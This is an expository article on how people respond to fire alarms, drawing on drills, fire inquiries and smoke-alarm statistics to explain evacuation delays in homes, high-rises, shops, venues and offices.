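| What the resident knows | Multiply the odds by | Chance of a real fire |
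| --- | --- | --- |
| The alarm is ringing | | 5% |
| It is ringing and the neighbours are staying indoors | 0.9 ÷ 0.98 = 0.92 | 4.6% |
| It is ringing and there is no smell of smoke | 0.4 ÷ 0.97 = 0.41 | 2.1% |
| It is ringing and there is a smell of smoke | 0.6 ÷ 0.03 = 20 | 51% |
| As above, and a neighbour is shouting "fire" | 20 × 10 = 200 | 91% |

Neighbours' calm is almost no evidence that there is no fire, because they are hearing the same alarm and would probably stay indoors at first either way. Yet residents give it a lot of weight. Allen Jones (2023), in *Influences on Resident's Fire Safety Behaviours*, a review for the Welsh Government, describes people who disregard signals they have noticed themselves and wait to see how others react, partly to avoid embarrassment. If everybody on a floor does this, they can all stay because they see nobody else reacting.

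The smell of smoke is strong evidence of a fire in this example only because it is rare in false alarms. In a building where burnt toast sets off the alarm, residents might smell smoke in 15% of false alarms, and the smell would then raise the chance of a fire to only 17%. A cue is much weaker evidence than it seems when the cause of a false alarm can also produce the cue.

### Is it unreasonable to stay?

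Most building fires don't kill anyone, so even with a 5% chance of fire, a resident who stays inside to avoid a quarter of an hour on the pavement takes only a small risk. Structure fires in the United States caused 2,855 deaths in 2013, about one for every 170 fires. In a building of 150 people, roughly the size of those in Proulx's drills, each resident's chance of dying in a fire would be about one in 26,000 if everyone shared the risk equally. With a 5% chance of fire, the risk of dying by staying when the alarm rings is about one in 510,000.

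In *The Science of Human Behaviour*, Shields and Proulx put the value of a life in fire regulation at around £1 million at the end of the 1990s. At that value, avoiding the danger is worth about £2 to a resident whose only cue is the alarm. If getting dressed and standing outside in the cold is a £5 nuisance, that resident does slightly better by staying. If the resident also smells smoke, leaving is worth about £20 and is plainly the better choice as long as the stairs are clear.

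The calculation is too crude to settle what anyone should do. Valuing a life at more than £2.6 million reverses the first answer, and plenty of people would value it higher. The average fire is also a bad guide to the rare one that spreads. Someone next door to the fire is in much more danger than someone ten floors below it, and neither can tell from the bell which they are. For a person who uses a wheelchair on the fifteenth floor, leaving is a burden worth far more than £5. Still, the case against ignoring a bare bell in a building with many false alarms is weaker than fire-safety advice usually implies, though ignoring a bell and a second cue is much harder to defend.

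Opening the front door to look takes a few seconds and can supply that second cue, but people who look may not then leave. Shalabi's *Minimizing Evacuation Response Times in Fires* describes a study of two high-rise residential fires in Hong Kong in 1997, in which only 5 of the 23 people who investigated evacuated, compared with 16 of the 22 who didn't investigate. About half of the investigators warned others, but hardly any of the rest did. Some investigators may have seen that they were in no danger, or found the way out already blocked, so these figures can't show that looking made people stay. They do suggest that people who look often go on to do other things instead of heading straight for the stairs.

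### Crying wolf

The "cry wolf" effect is a loss of response after repeated false alarms. It could work in two ways, with different consequences. A resident might learn that most bells are false and wait for a second cue, as in the calculation above, but would probably still respond promptly to smoke. Or a resident might stop noticing the bell. Psychologists call this habituation, and Shields and Proulx complained that fire codes ignored it. In their example, people who constantly see an emergency exit sign respond to it less and less, and sometimes not at all.

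According to NFPA Journal (2017), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, most people have experienced more false alarms than real emergencies, so they learn to assume that an alarm is false until something proves otherwise.

In 1980, Edelman studied a fire in a nursing home with about 250 residents. Of the 22 people interviewed who lived on the fire floor, only seven mentioned the alarm as their first sign of trouble. Some did nothing because they thought the alarm was false, and one closed the door to deaden the noise. Many remained uncertain until they saw flames. Whiting, who summarises the study, thinks earlier false alarms contributed to this response. They may also have affected which escape routes people chose, because residents knew that opening an emergency exit would set off the alarm, which had caused trouble before. All 85 people from that floor who escaped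 by the stairs used the central staircase, although three others were available and many had to walk towards the fire to reach it.

People can learn the same lesson from real fires that do little harm. A complex of about 3,000 households in Hiroshima had already had 69 fires when another broke out on the ninth floor of one of its buildings in 1996. Within half an hour, the flames had spread up the balconies to the twentieth floor. Most of the 77 residents who answered a survey had been very slow to start leaving, and in their experience firefighters usually put fires out early. Only 10% had learned of the fire from the alarm, while 55% were told by neighbours and 26% heard the fire engines.

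Neither case is a proper test of the cry-wolf effect. The nursing home had no comparison group with fewer false alarms, and its residents were frail. In Hiroshima, many residents may not have heard the alarm, and nobody can separate the effect of that from the effect of the 69 earlier fires. Mileti and Sorensen doubt that there is a general cry-wolf effect, but their review doesn't settle the question because many of the studies in it were about hurricanes and floods rather than fire alarms.

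Studies differ on how past experience of a fire affects people's responses. In *Behavioural responses to fire alarm in high-rise buildings in Hong Kong*, which covered 327 occupants, those who had experienced a building fire seemed likely to respond sooner, while some of the others would take an alarm for a false one or a test. But when British fire crews gave questionnaires to more than 2,000 people at nearly 1,000 fires, those with previous experience were less likely to leave at once and more likely to fight the fire. Both results could be right, because the Hong Kong study was about responses to an alarm and the British one covered everything people did at a fire. Experience may make people more ready to believe an alarm and also more confident that they can deal with the cause.

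Proulx and Richardson say that designers can halve false alarms by choosing reliable equipment and planning for its maintenance. That would spare residents a lot of annoyance, but they would still have little reason to believe any given alarm. In the example building, halving the false alarms raises the chance that a bell means fire from 5% to about 9.5%. To raise that chance to 50%, the building would have to eliminate 18 of its 19 false alarms.

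Explaining each alarm may be more practical. Proulx and Richardson recommend telling residents afterwards why the alarm went off, to build their confidence in the system. NFPA Journal recommends warning people before a test and giving an "all clear" when it is over. Residents who know about every test can disregard those alarms, so any other alarm is stronger evidence of a fire. That reasoning is sound, but neither article reports an experiment showing that residents later respond faster.

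### When an alarm doesn't mean leave

Many high-rise apartment buildings are designed so that most residents can stay in their flats during a fire. Each flat is enclosed in fire-resisting construction, so a fire should burn out or firefighters should reach it before it spreads to the neighbours. People in the burning flat leave, and everyone else stays unless smoke or heat reaches them or firefighters tell them to go. In Britain this is called "stay put". British blocks designed this way often have smoke alarms inside the flats but no common alarm, so residents are meant to respond differently to their own alarm than to a neighbour's heard through the wall.

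The policy keeps the stairs free for firefighters and spares hundreds of people a long descent that might take them into smoke. It also helps people who can't use stairs. Proulx and Yung define "egressibility", the counterpart of accessibility, as being able either to leave or to reach an area of safety unharmed. By that definition, staying in a well-protected flat can count as a successful evacuation.

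A 1997 fire in a 25-storey apartment building in Ottawa shows what can happen when most residents try to leave. Firefighters put the fire out within 10 minutes of the call, but they also used the building's speakers to tell all residents to evacuate. In the 213 completed questionnaires Proulx received, 83% of respondents said they had tried to leave in response to the alarm and the message, most of them after getting dressed and collecting belongings. All the respondents from above the fire floor had met smoke on the way, and only 54% of those who tried to leave got out. The others went back to their own flats or took refuge in someone else's.

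Most people obeyed the message, which made it a success by the standard of the Newcastle experiments. But obeying it took many of them into smoke, and afterwards many said that next time they would ignore such an instruction and stay at home. They had lost confidence in the advice, but not through a cry-wolf effect, since the fire had been real.

Speakers can also be used to tell residents to stay. *Fire Fighting in Canada* describes a Toronto high-rise fire in which an announcement over the building's system told tenants to shelter in place, seek refuge on their balconies and call 911 if they had difficulty. Fourteen residents and three firefighters went to hospital and were later released. Local advice now leaves some of the choice to residents. Ottawa Fire Services' *Fire Safety in High-Rise Buildings* has a section headed "To stay or go?" and explains how to keep smoke out with wet towels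 and tape, and when to move to the balcony.

Stay-put advice depends on the building containing the fire. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower in west London reached the combustible cladding and spread up the outside of the building. Seventy-two people died. The fire brigade kept to its stay-put advice until 2:47 a.m., almost two hours after the first emergency call, and operators repeated it to people who phoned from their flats. Martin Moore-Bick, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2019 that commanders should have ordered an evacuation about an hour earlier.

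From behind a closed door, a resident might not have been able to tell a fire the building could contain from one it couldn't. Gwynne and colleagues emphasise that people in this position depend heavily on information from others, since few will have seen the fire themselves. Firefighters may not know much more, because they also struggle to establish where the fire is, how bad it is and where the residents are. Sensible residents can therefore follow advice that is no longer right. They can't rely on their own sense of danger either. Research cited by Allen Jones found that people on lower floors felt safer and were less inclined to leave at once when an alarm sounded, but the fire at Grenfell started near the bottom of the building.

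Moore-Bick recommended giving firefighters a way to sound an evacuation signal in all or part of every high-rise residential building. A building with this system can keep its stay-put policy and still have an alarm that means residents should leave. Most residents would be hearing that signal for the first time, possibly in the middle of the night, after years of being told to stay where they are.

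## Smoke alarms in homes: waking sleepers and saving lives

The best evidence that alarms save lives comes from smoke alarms in homes. A smoke alarm on a bedroom ceiling is much closer to the people it warns than a bell in an apartment corridor, and a fire that sets it off is probably in their own home. The corridor bell often rings because of something in another flat, or for no reason.

### Deaths with and without a working alarm

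In the United States, working smoke alarms are associated with a 60% lower risk of dying in a home fire, according to National Fire Protection Association figures in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). For the earlier period of 2012 to 2016, *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) gives a rate of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 reported fires where an alarm operated, 54% lower than the rate of 12.3 where there was no alarm or it failed.

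The gap in England is smaller. *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), from MHCLG, the ministry responsible for English fire services, reports 26,180 home fires and 184 deaths in the year to March 2026. The death rates below are calculated from those totals.

| Smoke alarm in the home | Share of fires | Share of deaths | Deaths per 1,000 fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sounded and alerted someone | 48% | 38% | 5.6 |
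| Present, but did not sound or alerted nobody | 29% | 38% | 9.2 |
| None | 23% | 24% | 7.3 |

Where an alarm alerted someone, deaths per fire were a third lower than in all other homes (5.6 against 8.4). They were only about a quarter lower than in homes with no alarm, and because there were just 44 deaths in homes with no alarm, that difference could be chance. Part of the contrast with the United States comes from how the two countries classify small fires. In about half of the English cases where an alarm didn't operate, smoke never reached it. Many of those fires must have been minor, and including them lowers the death rate for homes without a working alarm. The American comparison leaves out fires too small to set off an alarm.

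Neither country's figures show how many deaths the alarms themselves prevented, because households with alarms differ from those without them in other ways. According to MHCLG's *Fire prevention and protection statistics, England, April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), 93% of English households say they have a working alarm, so at most 7% should have none, yet 23% of home fires were in homes without one. If people answered the survey truthfully, a home without an alarm is about four times as likely as other homes to have a fire that firefighters attend. Alarms may account for some of this difference by letting people put fires out before they need to call anyone, but households without alarms probably also have more fires for other reasons, and perhaps worse fires.

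In Ahrens's figures, alarms wired to the mains operated in 94% of fires large enough to trigger them, and battery alarms in 81%. If all that mattered was whether the alarm went off, homes with mains alarms would have had about 6.1 deaths per 1,000 fires and homes with battery alarms about 7.0. The actual rates were 3.6 and 8.4. Some of the extra difference may be a real benefit of mains alarms, which are more often linked so that all of them sound together. But codes also require mains alarms in new homes, so the comparison is partly between newer and older buildings.

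Differences in which fires get reported also distort the death rates, in both directions. A survey by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2004–2005 found that households dealt with 97% of home fires without the fire department. When an alarm goes off early enough for someone to put out a burning pan, that fire never enters the statistics. If alarms halved both the deaths and the number of reported fires, the death rate per reported fire wouldn't change. But automatic systems in some apartment buildings summon firefighters to many trivial fires, which adds those fires to the count and makes alarms look more protective than they are.

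### Giving alarms away

DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues avoided these problems by running a randomised trial in London, reported in *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms* (2002). They paired 40 deprived electoral wards by level of deprivation and chose one of each pair at random. In the chosen wards, a door-to-door programme gave away 20,050 alarms with batteries, fittings and an offer of free installation.

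Over the next two years, the rate of fire injuries was 1.3 times as high in those wards as in the others (95% interval 0.9 to 1.9), so the giveaway had no visible benefit. A researcher visited a sample of council homes 12 to 18 months after the giveaway and found installed, working alarms in 16% of homes in the wards that received them and 17% in the other wards. The programme had installed alarms for only 8% of the recipients, and most of the others had evidently never put theirs up or had let them stop working. The trial is good evidence against handing out alarms without installing them, but it couldn't test the effect of working alarms, because one group ended up with about as few as the other.

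After an earlier giveaway in Oklahoma City, deaths and hospital admissions from home fires fell by 80% in the area that received alarms, and didn't fall in the rest of the city. But the area was chosen for its unusually bad record, not at random, and DiGuiseppi and colleagues point out that such places tend to improve anyway.

In Dallas, volunteers and firefighters installed the alarms themselves in 8,134 houses where someone was home and agreed. Over an average of five years, the rate of fire deaths and injuries was 68% lower in those houses than in 24,346 others in the same neighbourhoods, or 63% lower after adjustment for demographic differences. That is close to the national figure of 60%, but the estimate is imprecise, and the unadjusted reduction could have been anywhere from 16% to 90%. People who accepted an alarm may also be more careful than those who didn't, which could explain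 part of the difference.

Later results from Dallas make it more likely that the alarms were responsible. The advantage shrank after the sixth year, when many of the alarms had probably stopped working. Ahrens reports that when the Dallas fire department revisited homes with alarms of this kind, 84% of the alarms still worked two years after installation, but only 27% did after six years. If the advantage had come from the households being more careful, there is no obvious reason it would have shrunk as the alarms failed.

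Better trials are unlikely. *Evaluating implementation of a fire-prevention injury prevention briefing in children's centres* explains that fire injuries are so rare that a trial of fire-safety education would have to be extremely large to detect a change in them. The two London boroughs had more than 300,000 residents, but only eight of the injuries recorded there were fatal.

### Waking people up

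Smoke alarms can help people most when they are asleep, since they then have little chance of noticing a fire any other way. In England, most fires start between 3 p.m. and 10 p.m., but the worst hour for fire deaths is between 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. OCFA, the fire service of Orange County in California, cites federal figures showing that half of American home fire deaths happen between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.

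If alarms save people mainly by waking them, the people who die despite a working alarm should be those for whom waking up isn't enough. Ahrens found this pattern. People who died despite a working alarm were less likely to have been asleep than people who died without one, and more likely to have been in the room where the fire began, to have been fighting the fire, to have a physical disability, or to be at least 75.

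An alarm's sound strongly affects whether it wakes someone. Smith, Kistamgari and Splaingard (2020), in *Optimizing smoke alarm signals*, tested four alarms on 150 adults aged 20 to 49 in bedrooms furnished to look like home. They taught each person to get up at the alarm and walk out of the door. They then monitored the sleeper's brain activity until it showed five minutes of the deepest sleep, and triggered an alarm at 85 decibels at the pillow. Everyone heard all four alarms, over two nights at least six days apart. One was the high tone found in many homes, at about 3,200 hertz, and another was a low tone of about 500 hertz, close to the 520-hertz signal used in other studies. The other two were a woman's and a man's voice shouting "Fire! Fire! Wake up! Get out of bed! Leave the room!"

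The same team had already tried most of these sounds on children aged 5 to 12, also at 85 decibels.

| Median seconds after the alarm began | Children awake | Children out of the door | Adults awake | Adults out of the door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High tone | over 300 | over 300 | 2 | 12 |
| Low tone | 4 | 41.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Woman's voice | 4 | 24 | 1 | 9 |

At least half the children were still asleep after five minutes of the high tone, while the low tone and the voice typically woke them in four seconds. In another of the team's experiments, a recording of the child's own mother woke 96% of children, and 83% got out. Later tests found that a stranger's voice worked as well, so manufacturers can use one recording for everybody. All the adults woke to the high tone except one man, who woke to the other three alarms.

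These adults were easier to wake than many people in real fires. They had passed a hearing test, were taking no medication that might affect their sleep and knew an alarm was coming. Dorothy Bruck, who had run some of the earlier waking experiments, reviewed the research in 2001 and found, according to Ahrens, that smoke alarms are less likely to wake young children, adults who are short of sleep, and people who have taken alcohol, marijuana or sleeping pills. The standard high tone is also a poor choice for older people, who often lose their hearing for high-pitched sounds. American standards have called for the low tone in sleeping areas since 2014, but many homes still have the high one.

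In real homes, the alarm is also seldom near the sleeper. Ahrens cites measurements in which a closed lightweight door cut the sound by 10 to 20 decibels, and each storey cut it by about another 20. In tests by Moinuddin, Bruck and colleagues, only a 105-decibel alarm consistently reached other rooms at more than the 75 decibels needed to wake people, and only with every door open. When they closed the doors, so little smoke escaped that alarms in the hallway and neighbouring rooms didn't detect it. They recommended linked alarms in every room.

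A smoke alarm can save someone who sleeps through it if neighbours hear it and help. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* describes a case from a project in Cape Town in which a drunk man fell asleep with a cigarette and set his bedding alight. His neighbours heard the alarm, put out the fire and got him out before he was seriously burned.

### What people do once they know

In the laboratory, adults left within seconds of waking because they had learned what the sound meant and had only one thing to do. People in real house fires usually do several things before leaving. Patricia Brennan, whose study of two high-rise fires appeared in the previous section, also interviewed people who had been through house fires, mostly in Melbourne. The Fire Code Reform Centre's *Response of Occupants close to Fire* (1998) describes 15 of these cases, with her estimates of how long each person took from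 the first cue.

Families often divide the tasks in a fire. In one house, a woman woke to strange noises, got up after about 15 seconds to check on her children, and saw smoke and a glow at the far end. She woke her husband and had the children outside within about a minute. He took between four and seven minutes to phone the fire brigade, collect belongings and leave, and then went back for more. In another house, four adults noticed smoke from a gas meter. One phoned the fire brigade in under 30 seconds, and all four were out within two minutes, though one went back in.

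Many people tried to put the fire out. A man who had fallen asleep on his sofa woke, probably because flames touched his hand, and found the table beside him burning. He threw water on it three or four times, beat at the flames, then woke his flatmate to help. They left when they heard the sirens, 5 to 15 minutes after he woke. Brennan thought people in houses could take such chances because they usually had several ways out. She expected people in hotel rooms and high-rise flats to be less willing to go looking for a fire.

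The interviews leave out anyone who died fighting a fire. But households deal with nearly all home fires themselves, so fighting a small one must usually work. The time someone takes to leave is therefore a poor measure of how well a home alarm worked. A person who spends two minutes smothering a pan fire has responded to the alarm, and may never need to leave.

### Informing people and moving them

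A fire alarm can tell people about a fire they don't know about, or prompt people to act when they have some evidence of a fire but haven't responded. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks alarms mainly inform people who don't know about the fire, and the evidence from homes largely supports this.

Chatham County's *Fall back, spring into fire safety*, a page from a fire department in Georgia, gives American figures for fire deaths in homes with working alarms. The alarm failed to alert the occupants in 28% of these deaths, about three times the 9% in which occupants were alerted but failed to respond. Investigators had to work this out afterward, and some of the people who "failed to respond" may have been unable to.

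Once a home alarm has woken people, few of the obstacles from the apartment drills remain. People can check for a fire in seconds, they have no strangers to look foolish in front of, and nobody else is responsible for their children. They also can't easily blame cooking for an alarm at three in the morning.

The experiments with children more clearly separate getting people's attention from getting them to act. The low tone and the woman's voice woke the children equally fast, but those who heard the voice were typically out of the door 17 seconds sooner. The researchers suggest that spoken instructions may help a child through the confusion of waking up, much as directive messages helped passengers in Newcastle who didn't know which way to go.

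The 27 cases Brennan collected from interviews and published reports show that people at home can have evidence of a fire and explain it away. One woman smelled burning, assumed it came from building work outside and shut the windows. She called the fire brigade 30 to 60 minutes after first smelling it, when she found a layer of smoke half a metre deep in the room where her television was burning. In another house, a couple in their sixties were absorbed in a film when they smelled smoke. The wife wanted to investigate, but her husband held her back. The fire was in a waste-paper bin behind their settee, and by one account it smouldered for 20 minutes before they moved. An alarm was a cue in only one or two of the 27 cases, so they can't show how well alarms prompt people who are already awake to act.

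## Shops, cinemas and offices: why some evacuations start within a minute

When researchers rang the alarm bells without warning in four large British stores, customers started to leave after about half a minute on average. They responded quickly even though a shop full of strangers seems a worse place for this than a family home. Many customers don't know the building, some are queuing to pay, and the alarm may be a plain bell like the one that left passengers standing in a Newcastle station for eight minutes.

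### Drills at Marks & Spencer

Shields and Boyce (2000) timed customers during unannounced evacuations of four Marks & Spencer stores. According to Lovreglio and colleagues, customers took an average of 25 seconds to start leaving in each of the two single-storey stores, and 31 and 37 seconds in the two three-storey stores. Samochine, Boyce and Shields (2005), in *An Investigation into Staff Behaviour in Unannounced Evacuations of Retail Stores*, added a repeat drill at the Belfast store and looked at what the staff did. Hidden cameras filmed each drill, which took place at three in the afternoon on a Thursday or Friday. Only the managers, their deputies and the safety officers knew about it in advance. The stores held 409 to 616 customers and emptied in 131 to 255 seconds.

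In the large majority of cases on video, customers stayed until a member of staff told them to go, rather than leaving in response to the bell. In questionnaires handed out at the exits, 46% of customers said their first sign of an emergency came from staff, 35% said it was the bell, and 15% said it was other people heading for the exits. Nobody used a public address system, so staff had to tell customers to leave in person.

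The staff hesitated too. They had been trained to stop serving and ask customers to leave by the nearest exit, but of the 102 whose first action was caught on camera, 61% waited or looked for more information. Only about a quarter began by sending customers out. Staff responses depended heavily on where they were working.

| Where staff were working | Staff observed | First sent customers out | First waited or sought information | Average seconds before helping the evacuation |
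| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop floor | 24 | 63% | 4% | 6 |
| Changing rooms | 10 | 20% | 60% | 13 |
| Coffee shop | 6 | 33% | 50% | 18 |
| Tills | 50 | 16% | 82% | 21 |
| Customer services | 12 | 0% | 92% | 26 |

The most likely reason for the difference is that staff at the tills and service desks were serving customers and had to interrupt a sale to respond. One assistant in Belfast went on serving for 57 seconds after the bell started. Marks & Spencer held its regular drills before opening or in the evening, when there were no customers, so the drills gave staff no practice at interrupting a sale.

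About a fifth of the staff acted only after a colleague prompted them. A few people on the shop floor responded to the bell within seconds, others followed them, and customers moved when staff told them to. Samochine and colleagues concluded that a core of reliable staff may be enough to get everyone moving. But a shop that depends on those few people could evacuate much more slowly when they are absent.

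Samochine and colleagues attribute most deaths in fatal shop fires to evacuations that started late because nobody had raised a general alarm. In many cases staff went to tell a manager instead of setting off the alarm, or lost time fighting a fire they weren't trained to deal with. The Marks & Spencer drills began with the alarm bell, so they left out this delay.

### The Woolworths fire in Manchester

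On 8 May 1979 a fire at the Woolworths store in the centre of Manchester killed ten people in or near its restaurant. It has become a standard example of people refusing to leave. According to the encyclopedia article *Woolworths Manchester fire*, people, mostly in the restaurant, stayed despite alarms, requests from staff and visible smoke, and some kept queuing at an abandoned till.

*Fire at Woolworths Manchester, 8 May 1979*, by Foster, who investigated the fire for the company's insurers, gives a different impression. At 13:25 a contractor on a ladder noticed flames in furniture stacked behind a row of wardrobes on the second floor, which also held the 208-seat restaurant. Much of the furniture contained polyurethane foam. Within about two minutes of the stock catching fire, smoke reached 2 metres down from the ceiling across the whole floor. By then the evacuation of the restaurant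 had already begun. Nine customers collapsed and died very close to one of the escape staircases, and an employee died nearby. The FBU, the firefighters' union, says he was Cyril Baldwin, 68, and that he was trying to rescue shoppers.

People who died so close to a staircase were probably trying to reach it, although some may have set off too late. The two best-known stories of reluctant diners are weaker evidence, and neither is about someone who died. A witness told the news site Mancunian Matters that she remembered reading in a newspaper about a man who had to be dragged out because he wanted to finish his meal. The Woolworths Museum's *Carelessness, complacency ... catastrophe* tells a similar story of an elderly woman who insisted on finishing the pot of tea she had paid for, but sets it in the Colchester branch, which burned down in 1973 with no injuries. People may have mixed up the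 two fires, or diners may have lingered at both.

According to Hansard (1979), the Home Secretary asked a committee of the fire service's advisory councils to investigate. The inquiries found, according to the Woolworths Museum, that staff had failed to call the fire brigade, the alarm had not sounded in the staff areas, and some exit doors were locked, though the locked doors had not directly contributed to the deaths. The smoke was toxic and hid the exits, leaving people less than a minute to reach safety. Sime included Woolworths among the disasters he reviewed for delays in warning the public.

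There is little evidence that diners' reluctance to move explains the ten deaths, although some may well have been slow. Even a prompt response might not have saved everyone. Customers in the Marks & Spencer stores started to leave after about half a minute, and the stores still took between two and a little over four minutes to empty. A single floor should clear faster than a whole store, but if smoke fills it in about two minutes, people have almost no time to hesitate.

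### Audiences that leave together

Cinema and theatre audiences can start to leave even sooner than shoppers. Lovreglio and colleagues report that in Nilsson and Johansson's (2009) Swedish cinema evacuations, people set off after an average of 18 seconds in one run with an alarm signal and 27 seconds in another. The averages were 31 to 33 seconds with recorded voice messages, probably because people listened to the message before getting up. A message saves time when people would stay seated after hearing only a bell, but in these cinemas the signal was enough to make them leave.

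Galea and colleagues (2017) interrupted a live performance in a large British theatre with a recorded message. The 338 people they timed took an average of 21 seconds to start leaving. In another British theatre, the average was 56 seconds.

People in these audiences also started to leave at nearly the same time. The standard deviation of start times was 5 to 7 seconds in Nilsson and Johansson's runs, but nearly 3 minutes in two of Proulx's apartment drills, about as long as the average delay. An audience sits in one room, hears the same thing and has little reason to stay once the show stops. People in it can also see when others stand up, whereas residents inside their own apartments can't see the first neighbour leave. The similar timing doesn't prove that people copied each other, since a clear signal could also have made them all get up at once.

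Other people can delay someone's evacuation as well as prompt it. *A study of staff pre-evacuation behaviors in a Malaysian hotel* (Noumeur, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2024) cites Nilsson and Johansson for both effects.

Kinateder and Warren (2016) tested the two effects separately. A fire alarm went off while each of 150 participants did a visual task. Some participants were alone, and others had a companion who was part of the experiment and either left or ignored the alarm. Compared with participants who were alone, those with a companion were more likely to leave if the companion left and less likely to leave if the companion stayed. The second result resembles what Latané and Darley found in 1968 when they filled a waiting room with smoke.

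Half of Kinateder and Warren's participants were in a real room, and half were in a virtual copy of it with a computer-generated companion. The pattern was the same in both, but the companion who stayed had less influence in virtual reality. Experiments with virtual crowds may therefore underestimate how much calm people nearby delay others. Virtual reality may reproduce timing better. Noumeur and colleagues report that Arias and colleagues (2022) found similar pre-evacuation times when they ran similar hotel evacuations in a real building and in virtual reality.

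### One siren, two rooms

Friends influenced each other in both ways during a drill in a bar. For *Evacuation Response Behaviour in Unannounced Evacuation of Licensed Premises*, Boyce, McConnell and Shields had the manager set off the siren at a quarter past midnight on a Sunday in February. There were 239 people in the building, and only the owner and the manager knew about the drill.

Customers in the lounge, where there were 72 people, noticed the siren but mostly carried on. Of the 24 whose first reaction was clear on video, 21 responded within five seconds, perhaps helped by floodlights that the researchers had set to come on with the alarm. After 40 seconds, only 8 of the 40 people whose activities the researchers could follow had stopped what they were doing. The manager then spoke over the public address system for 18 seconds, and another 17 stopped during the announcement. They started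 to leave after 85 seconds on average.

Two people in a group near the door were so deep in conversation that they didn't react until a friend, who had heard the doorman, told them to go. Elsewhere, at 16 seconds, a woman told two men that the doorman was opening the front door. At 62 seconds she got up and pointed, but one of the men shook his head and she sat down again. The men kept chatting and drinking until 117 seconds, when a staff member gently tried to move one of them by the arm.

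The friend near the door sped up the others by telling them news they had missed. The man who shook his head gave the woman no evidence that she was safe, but she would have had to leave her companions behind to go. People in a group may therefore leave as late as its most reluctant member. Nine of the 40 people in the same room went back to their drinks, and two clearly meant to finish them. That makes the stories about how Woolworths diners behaved more believable, though it can't show what happened in Manchester.

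In the function room next door, the DJ stopped the music seven seconds after the siren started and told people to leave by the back exit. The DJ repeated this until everyone had heard it several times, and told them to leave their coats and bags behind. All 152 people had joined the queue within 140 seconds, but the room took 394 seconds to empty. Many people stopped on the steps just outside, where they felt safe, and blocked the way for those behind. The flow through the door fell from about 59 people a minute to about 29.

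The two rooms emptied in the same way as the office floor and the packed hall in the first section. In the lounge, the last start the researchers could time came after 172 seconds, and the room was empty 27 seconds later. An earlier announcement would have emptied it sooner. In the function room, a quicker start would have helped little, but having someone outside to keep people moving up the steps would have helped a lot.

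The DJ's early instructions probably helped, since people in the lounge waited much longer for theirs. Boyce and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because many people in the function room were already standing beside the exit.

### What delayed people in an office fire

In 2008 a fire broke out near the bottom of a 32-storey American office building late on a winter afternoon. Kuligowski and Hoskins (2010), in *Occupant Behavior in a High-rise Office Building Fire*, used questionnaires from 375 occupants to work out what had lengthened the pre-evacuation time. The occupants' own estimates of this time averaged 10.4 minutes and ranged from 1 to 45.

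The building's voice system told people below the fifth floor to evacuate, and told everyone higher up that they were in a safe place and should wait. Within five minutes a second recording told people on floors 5 to 7 to go down three floors and again told those above to stay. About 15 minutes later a live announcement told everybody to leave, but on some upper floors the recording telling people to stay was playing at the same time.

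Kuligowski and Hoskins fitted a regression, which estimates how much each factor adds to the delay when the others are held constant.

| Factor | Change in delay, minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Being on floor 8 or above, with instructions to wait | +7.3 |
| Each kind of waiting, such as carrying on working | +1.6 |
| Each kind of help given to others | +1.2 |
| Each preparation, such as getting a coat or saving files | +0.6 |
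| Each way of looking for information | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Any fire training in the building | −1.4 |
| Feeling at risk | 0.0 (could be chance) |

Being on a floor where the system told people to wait caused by far the largest delay. Much of that delay came from people following the instruction, so it shouldn't be counted as ignoring an alarm. Most people below the eighth floor left within five minutes. Even on the higher floors, many left before the live announcement, some within two and a half minutes of the first message.

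Over 90% of people did at least one thing to get ready. The average person did nearly two, which added about a minute. Looking for information had little effect overall, but people who felt at risk spent about two minutes less on each attempt than those who didn't. Feeling at risk may therefore shorten the search for information even when it doesn't visibly change the average delay.

The regression explained only 29% of the variation in delay, and the evidence on helping, preparing and training was weak. The estimated effects of people's actions on delay may also be too high, because someone who stayed longer for another reason had more time to help colleagues or pack a bag. Only about 15% of the building's usual population returned the questionnaire, though some of the others had already gone home.

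When the messages conflicted, people turned to those in charge. At least a third received further instructions from managers or floor wardens, and on some floors a manager sent people out while the recording played instructions to stay. Someone with authority could resolve the conflict faster than another announcement could, but the fire started near the end of the working day, and many of the wardens had already left.

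### Practice

Rehearsing an evacuation may help more than learning about it. Noumeur and colleagues questioned staff immediately after an unannounced drill at a Malaysian hotel in October 2021. An alarm sounded, and a recorded message told staff to leave at once and said this was not a drill. There were no guests to evacuate, but most staff still began by investigating, waiting or carrying on with what they were doing.

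Among the 80 staff in the analysis, each step up in drill experience cut the odds of reporting a delay of one to three minutes, rather than a minute or less, by about three-quarters. Drills made no clear difference to delays of over three minutes. Neither fire training nor experience of an earlier fire had a clear effect.

This evidence is weak because the staff estimated their own times and nobody assigned them to drills at random. Keener employees may have attended more drills. Noumeur and colleagues also report that staff who knew the evacuation procedure left sooner, but the figure in their regression indicates the opposite unless a higher score meant knowing less. This makes it somewhat unclear how to interpret the result for drills.

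In the office fire, training was associated with a shorter delay, but "training" ranged from reading a pamphlet to taking part in a drill. The Marks & Spencer staff had trained regularly but mostly still waited. Practice may help most when it includes the difficult part, such as breaking off a sale with a customer waiting. That explanation would fit all three studies, but none of them tested it.

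### The slowest few

Delays vary greatly between buildings in the database compiled by Lovreglio and colleagues. In one Irish primary school drill, classes started to leave after an average of 8 seconds. Students took 36 seconds to start leaving one American university residence and 60 seconds in another. Both residences used the three-pulse signal that hardly anyone recognised in Proulx and Laroche's survey. People in libraries took about 1 to 1.6 minutes.

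The tasks people must finish before going outside can affect the delay more than their beliefs about the alarm. In drills at Russian kindergartens, the average delay was 27 seconds in summer and 4 minutes in winter, when the children needed warm clothes. In winter drills where staff wrapped the children in blankets instead, the average was 39 seconds.

Averages hide the people who start very late. If starting times follow the log-normal distribution that Purser described, the mean and standard deviation (SD) are enough to estimate the long tail of late starters:

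σ² = ln(1 + SD² ÷ mean²)

median = mean ÷ √(1 + SD² ÷ mean²)

time by which 99% have started = median × e^(2.33σ)

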